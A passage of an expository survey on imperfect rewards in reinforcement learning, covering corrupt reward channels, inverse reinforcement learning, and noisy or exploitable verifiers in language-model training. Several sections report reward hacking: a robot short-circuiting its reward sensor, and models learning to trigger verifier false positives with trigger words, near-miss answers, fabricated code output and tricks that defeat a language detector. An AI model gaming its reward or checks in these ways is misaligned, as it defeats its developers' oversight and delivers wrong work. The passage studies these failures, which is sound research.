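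u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Their discount factor can vary from step to step, which lets the theorem cover tasks with and without an end.

Circling the floor breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be a clockwise move out of some cell and B a counterclockwise one. If the robot entered the cell clockwise, the owner prefers A, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If it entered counterclockwise, the owner prefers B, so u(B) must be greater than u(A).

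Adding the direction of the last move to the state fixes this. The floor then has 12 states instead of 6, plus one for the start, and the reward can be 1 for the first move along the ring and for each later move in the same direction as the one before. Circling still returns 10, while a robot that shuttles between two cells gets 1 for its first move and nothing afterwards. This goal needs very little memory, but if the reward depended on the robot's entire history, the state would have to include all of it. Four possible moves give about a trillion different sequences of 20 moves, so the robot would hardly ever meet the same state twice.

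Some attitudes to risk also require the agent to remember past rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer wants a high average total but dislikes variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer weights variance more than twice as heavily as the average, the second plan is better, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it. Once the state includes that reward, a Markov reward can make the plan optimal.

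More memory doesn't make every goal expressible as a reward. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average.

| Plan | Parcels | Energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 12 | No |
| A or staying parked, with equal chances | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| B or staying parked, with equal chances | 4 | 6 | Yes |

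The owner prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit, but prefers the coin flip with B to the coin flip with A. These preferences violate independence, so no utility function can represent them, and neither can any reward, even one that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can also violate continuity. Engineers usually keep such a constraint separate from the reward, or replace it with a penalty for energy use and accept a somewhat different goal.

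### When the agent sees a corrupted reward

Even a designer who has found the perfect reward function still has to deliver it, through a sensor, a program or a person. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but two reward functions. The true reward R(s) says how good state s is by the designer's standards, on a scale from 0 to 1. A corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

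R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

The agent receives only the observed reward R̂, but its regret is measured in the true reward R. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it observe the maximum reward. Similarly, in CoastRunners, the true reward would depend on the race, and the observed reward is far too high in the lagoon. Random sensor noise would average out over repeated visits, but the error in the shower is the same every time, so the robot learns nothing by going back.

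Everitt and colleagues proved that a robot that knows its reward might be corrupt cannot work out the true reward without further assumptions. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. The result covers every learning algorithm, because "policy" here includes any way of learning from experience.

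The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first turns its input round, so that C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is then

C⁻(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, R(s))

which is exactly what the agent observes in the original. It therefore behaves in the same way in both worlds. Suppose it acts for t steps and earns a total true reward of G in the original, where the best policy would earn M and the worst m. Every step's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the agent earns t − G in the mirror world. The best policy there is the one that was worst in the original, and it earns t − m. The agent's regrets are

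- in the original world, M − G
- in the mirror world, (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets sum to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. We complete the proof by choosing the original world where M − m is largest.

Suppose the household robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. In one world, the reward signal in the shower is faulty, and the true reward there is 0. In the mirror world, the true reward in the shower is 1, but the signal in the kitchen is faulty, and the true reward there is only 0.2.

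| Behaviour over 100 steps | True reward, shower faulty | Regret | True reward, kitchen faulty | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in the shower | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Bakes cakes | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Spends half its time on each | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

People find the first world far more plausible because they know what showers and cakes are for, but the robot has only its observations, which are the same in both worlds.

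Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since a reward that may be corrupt in any way has no connection to the true one. No designer considers every possible corruption equally worrying, so it is more useful to ask how much an agent has to know about the errors before it can learn.

### Why a cautious Bayesian agent can still fail

Everitt and colleagues assume a modest amount of knowledge about the rewards. Some states are known to be safe, meaning that their observed rewards are always right, and at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and where good states are plentiful. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

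They then consider two idealised agents that start with a probability for each possible world and update it as they learn. One maximises the observed reward. The other maximises the expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence, so a high reading alone gives it no reason to stand in the shower. Both can still do almost as badly as possible.

Suppose there are ten risky rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and that at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting them all, the second agent will normally settle in one, say the room with an observed reward of 1. But it would observe the same rewards if the true rewards of that room and the room showing 0.1 were swapped. In that case the agent receives a true reward of 0.1 per step for ever when it could have received 1, so its regret is 0.9 per step. With n risky states, the regret is 1 − 1/n per step.

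This is a worst case. If the agent's initial probabilities are sensible, such a swap is unlikely, and no other policy would do better on average by those probabilities. The theorem shows that careful reasoning about corruption cannot replace evidence of it. The agent never gets any, because each room's reward is visible only from inside that room. (Picking at random among the good-looking rooms, a method known as quantilisation, reduces the worst-case loss if corrupt rooms are rare.)

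### Feedback from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues' solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, once the household robot is back in the laboratory, its supervisor might show it a video of itself standing in the shower and rate that behaviour. The short circuit affects only the feedback the robot receives in the shower, so it does not corrupt this rating.

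A house with only a kitchen and a shower shows the difference this makes. Suppose that every reward is 0 or 1, that at most one of the two rooms is corrupt, and that the robot observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. If each room gives information only about itself, three possibilities remain:

- Both observations are right.
- The shower is corrupt, and both rooms are worth 0.
- The kitchen is corrupt, and both rooms are worth 1.

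Now suppose the robot can get ratings of both rooms while in either room, and each time the kitchen gets 0 and the shower gets 1. These ratings could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, so they must be right.

In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the whole true reward function as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. A rating from a safe state is always right. Otherwise the agent takes the majority rating, which is right because at most q ratings come from corrupt states and at least q + 1 are correct. For example, if at most two rooms are corrupt, five ratings of the shower from different rooms are enough. Once the agent knows the true reward, it can use an ordinary learning algorithm, and its regret per step goes to zero.

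Knowing that some states are safe and that few are corrupt is therefore not enough, since the Bayesian agents knew both. The agent also needs ratings of a state that come from other states. Everitt and colleagues' proof assumes the agent wanders at random, so its upper limit on the time needed to collect these ratings is high. For the six-cell floor, the limit is about 10.6 million steps, but a robot that moved deliberately from cell to cell would need far fewer.

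They list several possible sources of decoupled feedback. A person could occasionally evaluate a situation carefully, or the agent could learn what people value from stories or infer an expert's goal by watching the expert. Their assumption fits a faulty sensor whose error depends on the robot's location, but not a supervisor who is wrong about showers wherever the robot is. That supervisor's ratings would all agree, so the majority vote would produce the same mistake.

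### What people's behaviour leaves open

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an expert's behaviour and infers the reward function that the expert seems to be maximising. This appears to avoid the reward channel, but people make mistakes, so the algorithm has to decide which actions reflect what the expert wants and which result from bad planning.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never determine a person's reward function. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A trivial example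 is a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is.

A man who plays chess every evening and always loses may want to win and be bad at chess, may want to lose and be good at it, or may want nothing and move his pieces out of habit. All three explanations predict the same moves, so watching more games doesn't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly. An observer who has to act on the person's behalf is in the same position as the household robot. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' theorem to show that such an observer can't rule out a regret of half the maximum.

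Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The person's reward is 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and they maximise it perfectly.
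- The person's reward is −1 for doing what they do, and they minimise it perfectly.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these explanations add almost nothing to that. One can also take any explanation (p, R), where p is the planner and R is the reward, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back. The new explanation fits equally well and is only slightly longer, but it implies that the person wants the opposite.

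They then argue, without proof, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because these details also affect behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour has to contain them in some form. If people's behaviour really does come from pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program might contain those goals. Even then, the reversed explanation would remain a problem, because a difference of a few bits in length is a poor reason to decide what someone wants.

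People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that an algorithm needs some of these assumptions too. The virtual dogs that learned best from online workers had one such assumption built in, that praise usually follows a correct move.

### Whether realistic assumptions are enough

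Any workable assumption about how people act will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much such errors affect the inferred reward. The algorithm has a model of how people act for each possible value of the unknown reward parameters, and it picks the values that make the observed behaviour most likely.

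In the worst case, even a tiny error in the model of human behavior can ruin the result. This has been shown for tasks with continuous actions, using a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but differs on precisely the actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

Their more hopeful result assumes that the model and the person both respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. The formal condition is strong log-concavity, with a constant c that measures how strong it is. Then

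average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

where the model's error is its KL divergence from the person's behaviour. This is zero when the two give every action the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. A better model of people therefore guarantees a smaller possible error in the inferred reward.

The guarantee can be loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error when it has the wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 for the model and 0.91 for the person, the bound is about 8.9. A divergence that large would allow the model to underestimate a typical action's probability by a factor of thousands, so the experiments are more informative than the bound here.

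In three small grids, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a larger, unknown reward further away, past squares of lava. Some of them underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about the future. In a version of Lunar Lander, the algorithm had to infer where the landing pad was from how pilots flew when they misjudged their engines or were still learning. In every case, small errors in the model of the person's behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward.

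Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then changed the algorithm's model of the player in stages, from a near-perfect pilot towards this policy. The algorithm inferred the pad's position more accurately as the model became more like the real players, without any sudden failures.

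In all of these tests, only one number in the reward was unknown. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, let the reward be any function of states and actions. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where one reverses the other's ranking. If the algorithm assumes an even slightly wrong discount factor for the person, or an even slightly wrong model of the environment, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward it infers and the person's actual reward.

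Potential-based shaping explains why. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 can't distinguish a reward function from the same function plus a shaping term for γ = 0.90, since both lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the term gives one state a potential of 1,000. If the person's discount factor is really 0.91, the term no longer cancels out. Entering that state adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900. Leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000, which discounting reduces to 910, so each visit produces a net loss of 10. For the cleaning robot, this loss would be ten times the reward for docking.

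Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by squared distance. By that measure, a reward function multiplied by a tiny number is very close to its negation, although the two rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate found that one kind of mistake, misjudging how random the person's choices are, does no harm in the standard models.

The two papers are compatible. It would be strange to attribute a reward with a hidden potential of 1,000 to anyone, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such rewards beforehand might avoid their negative results. Hong and colleagues excluded them by allowing only one number to vary. So realistic assumptions can be enough in a narrow task, where a designer knows what kind of thing the person wants and lacks only the details. For people's preferences in general, nobody has a list of candidate rewards that is both short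 enough to be safe and certain to include the right one. Nobody can derive that list from behaviour either, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

An algorithm could also try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a test in which a neural network learned how the demonstrator plans. This method could infer rewards better than an algorithm that assumed the wrong bias. However, replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural network reduced accuracy much more than learning the bias improved it.

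## Random errors and exploitable errors in the reward

Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can be sure of recovering the true reward if every kind of corruption is possible. Most real errors are milder than this worst case. RLVR is a convenient setting for measuring how much harm they do, because many mathematical and programming problems come with a nearly perfect verifier. Researchers can corrupt its rewards by a known amount, train a language model on them, and then use the original verifier to count how many problems the model solves.

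A false positive occurs when a verifier rewards a wrong response, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it rewards. A false negative occurs when it doesn't reward a correct response, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses it doesn't reward. These rates measure how often the verifier errs but not which responses it misjudges, which often matters more.

### Random errors shrink the signal

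Suppose that the errors are random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is right. Let f₊ be the false positive rate and f₋ the false negative rate. A right response then earns 1 − f₋ on average, and a wrong one earns f₊. The difference is

J = (1 − f₋) − f₊

This is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. If a language model answers correctly with probability p, its average reward is f₊ + Jp. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, leaves

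- for a right response, (1 − f₋) − (f₊ + Jp) = J(1 − p)
- for a wrong response, f₊ − (f₊ + Jp) = −Jp

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J.

For example, suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7.

| | Perfect verifier | Imperfect verifier |
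|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a right answer | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average reward overall | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Right answer, compared with the average | +0.6 | +0.42 |
| Wrong answer, compared with the average | −0.4 | −0.28 |

The update still points in the right direction, but it is 70% of its former size. If the verifier accepted answers at random, J would be 0 and there would be no signal. If it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, J would be negative and the update would point in the wrong direction.

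GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change as well. In this example they barely change it, from 0.490 to 0.485. But when the model is right 99% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.10 with the perfect verifier and 0.41 with the imperfect one, and the signal drops to 17% of its size with the perfect verifier. Random errors therefore weaken the signal most when the model already solves a problem almost every time.

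### Whether noise changes the speed or the destination

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow training down or also change where it ends up. They treated a model's responses to a problem as either good or bad and worked out how the share of bad ones, w, changes under GRPO:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. One factor of w(1 − w) is the slope from Razin and colleagues' example with two responses. The other converts a change in the model's parameters into a change in probability. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

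- If J is positive, wrong answers die out, provided that the model sometimes gives a right one.
- If J is zero, the share of wrong answers doesn't change on average.
- If J is negative, wrong answers spread until there are no right ones left.

On this account, training with a verifier that has a J of 0.5 reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one, but takes roughly twice as many steps. The slowdown is greater late in training, when the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier but only to 1/t with one that has false negatives. Ten times as many steps would cut the remaining errors by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second.

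To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They flipped the test results at random for each response and measured accuracy on 594 other problems with the uncorrupted tests. The model's accuracy before training was 12.8%. Each row below is an average of five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
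|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. It is less clear whether every positive J leads to the same final accuracy. Accuracy rose throughout training for every positive J, but the runs ended after two passes through the data, too soon to see whether the noisy runs would catch up.

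Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one with false negatives did better than the one with false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-training rates, but those rates favour a verifier without false negatives. Their equation explains the gap better at the start of training. When a model solves 12.8% of problems, σ is 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so learning should begin more than twice as fast with the false negatives. This estimate is rough because some problems are much harder for the model than others.

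The prediction that training ends in the same place also holds only without the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. These runs had no such penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J then leaves the model closer to where it started, however long training continues.

### Flipping 40% of the rewards

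In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematical problems with PPO. They flipped every reward, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, for a random share f of the questions, so both error rates equal f and J is 1 − 2f.

The model began at about 5% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. It peaked at 75.85% without flips and still reached 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, although J was only 0.2. With 50% flipped, J was zero and the model failed to learn.

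Other models were less robust. Qwen-2.5-3B still learned at 40%, but more slowly than the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than either even with clean rewards, and its accuracy fell to zero at 30%. J was still positive there, at 0.4, so by Rad and colleagues' equation the model should have learned slowly. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

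Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected that flipping single responses would only slow training slightly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found the reverse. They trained two models on short Python problems with three unit tests each, where the reward is the share of tests passed. These are the best rewards the models reached on 90 held-out problems when 10% of the results were flipped in different ways:

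| What the flips applied to | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a problem at once | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response to the problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the rewards of a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is J = 1 − 2f times the clean one. Flipping single responses can also give equally correct answers different advantages. Suppose all four of a model's answers to 17 × 24 are right. Flipping the whole group turns four 1s into four 0s, and GRPO learns nothing either way. Flipping one response gives it an advantage of −1.73 and the other three +0.58. Such updates cancel out on average, but they add noise to training. Most of the rows for single responses and tests come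 from only one or two runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's results late in training were within 1 point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, about 2 points below them at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and the data are consistent with a drop of 2.9 points at 20% noise.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in a single run each. Lv and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions with learned reward models. A reward model with 75% accuracy gave nearly as good results as one with 85%, but one with 65% did much worse. The 65% model's scores also varied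 the least, and Razin and colleagues showed that low variance by itself slows learning, so the drop can't be attributed to accuracy alone.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

When a language model acts as the verifier, its mistakes are rarely random. It may tend to accept responses that open confidently, or to reject those that use unusual notation. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on something about the problem or the response other than whether the response is right. The household robot's short circuit in the shower was a systematic error. The model being trained can learn to avoid or cause such errors, so the error rates can change during training.

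They chose a task with answers that a program can check exactly, sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with three to six numbers. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new problems. Both models started at around 20%, and then took the same test after training with different errors built into the verifier:

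| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
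| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that the random errors delay learning. That fits Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points. But OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, and 500 steps were too few to tell whether it would have recovered.

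Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, and at first almost all the right answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a long delay.

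Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer earned the reward. All four responses to a problem then usually scored 1, so their advantages were zero and learning stopped.

The effect of rewarding a trigger word can depend a lot on what else the model does when it uses the word. A model trained with "Certainly" opened its responses with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. It had learned some arithmetic by the time every response was earning the reward, and its accuracy stayed at that level. Models trained with "python" wrote Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. One response gave −33.054 for the sum above, which equals 79.637.

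Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't allow for this collapse. None of these false-positive rules rejects a right answer, so J is 1 minus the false positive rate and cannot fall below zero. The equation therefore predicts that accuracy will rise or stay the same. It fails because it assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of being rewarded. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems when it works by hand and none when it writes Python, but every Python response gets a reward of 1. Responses worked by hand get only 0.2 on average, so training makes Python more common, and accuracy falls to zero as the model stops working by hand.

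The rule against English is the opposite case. J was close to zero at the start, and the models learned anyway.

### Why the initial error rate doesn't predict the outcome

To predict which triggers do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a pattern t. They take the responses that contain t, compute the advantage each would have had with a perfect verifier, and average these advantages:

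C(t) = average true advantage of the responses containing t

Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers to a problem. With a perfect verifier, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. A phrase that appears only in the two right answers has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears only in the two wrong answers has −1. A phrase that appears in one right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.

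They then looked for three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. They trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs cover the main outcomes:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
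|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases were about equally common, so they would have triggered errors at about the same rate, but one run plateaued and the other collapsed. "To the result" can appear in a normal solution, as in "add 740.756 to the result", and OLMo kept solving problems while using it. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and OLMo ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering.

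Rarer phrases followed a different pattern. "Let me verify" tended to appear in wrong answers, so it became less common as the model learned to solve the problems, before it could spread, and the run did about as well as one with a perfect verifier. "Add the first" appeared in good solutions and spread with them until nearly every response earned the reward.

Removing some of a verifier's errors can make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept only those above, or only those below. It made fewer errors at the start, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. Aiming for the right answer was still a good way to earn the reward when the errors were on both sides, but when they were on one side, the models could probably earn more reward by aiming too high or too low, depending on the side.

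The effect of an error also depends on the model and on how reliably the trigger works. The "python" trigger did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, because the model never wrote the word during training. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the two main models stopped using the word and learned almost normally.

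### Wrong answers in the answer key

If a verifier's answer key has a mistake, such as 398 for 17 × 24, the verifier rejects every right answer to that problem and accepts a specific wrong one, so J is negative for that problem. Unlike a random flip, the error is the same every time the problem comes up.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the case where these wrong answers are a model's own mistakes. They started from an existing set of answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had supposedly got wrong, but 8 of the 20 they sampled were right. In some cases the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checking program had failed to match equivalent expressions. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposed mistakes, and inspected samples by hand.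 This removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

They then trained the same model on these answers with GRPO. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did when trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training. The average loss across the benchmarks rose with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

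During training, the model earned a 149% higher average reward from the wrong answers than from the right ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. The range of its responses also narrowed faster. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, where rewarding the model's existing mistakes weakens the incentive to explore other answers. They also tested five modified algorithms with half of the answers wrong, and none recovered the lost performance. One of these, from Cai, Wang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), corrects the updates for known error rates.

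The same thing happens with ordinary human mistakes. BIRD is a widely used set of questions about databases, each with an SQL query that should answer it. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of them and found that 372 (62%) contained errors. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original questions than on the corrected ones.

### How often real verifiers err, and in which direction

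Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Among the verifiers with both error rates measured are the following, with J worked out from the two rates:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
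| Weak language model grading medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak language model grading science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

J is well above zero in every row, so if the errors were random, training with any of these verifiers would work.

Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of their language, format or notation. Small differences in settings can have a large effect. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers.

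Unit tests accept wrong programs more often than they reject correct ones, because they leave cases untested. A program searching for loopholes found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct reference solution.

Language models used as judges err mostly by accepting responses they should reject, and simple triggers can make this far worse. When a response consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. In one training run that used a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:".

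A false positive does little harm if a model can't learn to trigger it. The tests for one set of Python problems accepted 15.3% of the programs that more thorough tests rejected. Training on the weaker tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy under proper tests hardly changed.

This distinction explains most of the disagreement between "good enough" and "destructive". Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so a wrong reward in one pass was usually correct in the next, while Zhu and Kang's wrong answers stayed wrong throughout training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also found a study where purely random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study had a fixed training budget and a penalty for drifting from the original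 model, both of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. Llama's collapse at 30% flips still has no such explanation.

This evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. Some Qwen models improve even on random rewards, so other models may not tolerate noise as well. This concern applies less to Egashira and colleagues' work, because they also used OLMo, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and generated new problems for every step. However, they planted the triggers themselves, in a task much simpler than most that developers care about.

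Almost all of the measured error rates also come from fixed sets of responses, whereas a verifier used in training judges responses from a model that keeps changing. In one comparison, a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison involved no reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi found no direct measurement of how often a model learns during training to exploit errors that fixed tests miss.

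## Cases in which training succeeds on a wrong or random reward

In some experiments, agents have learned good behaviour from rewards that were zero everywhere, random or reversed. One language model gained more than 20 points on a mathematics test when trained with a verifier whose Youden's J was zero, meaning that it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate. By Rad and colleagues' equation, a model should learn nothing on average from such a verifier. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something else.

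### Learning from recordings with the reward reversed

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try new actions. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so a researcher can replace the rewards and leave the rest unchanged. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced each true reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its own negative. They then trained agents with five algorithms on dozens of datasets.

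One task was hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. On several hopper datasets, agents trained on the wrong rewards did better than both the policy that collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it. A few beat agents trained on the true reward. The true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up, so the reversed reward penalised staying up. Agents trained on it still tended to stay up for longer.

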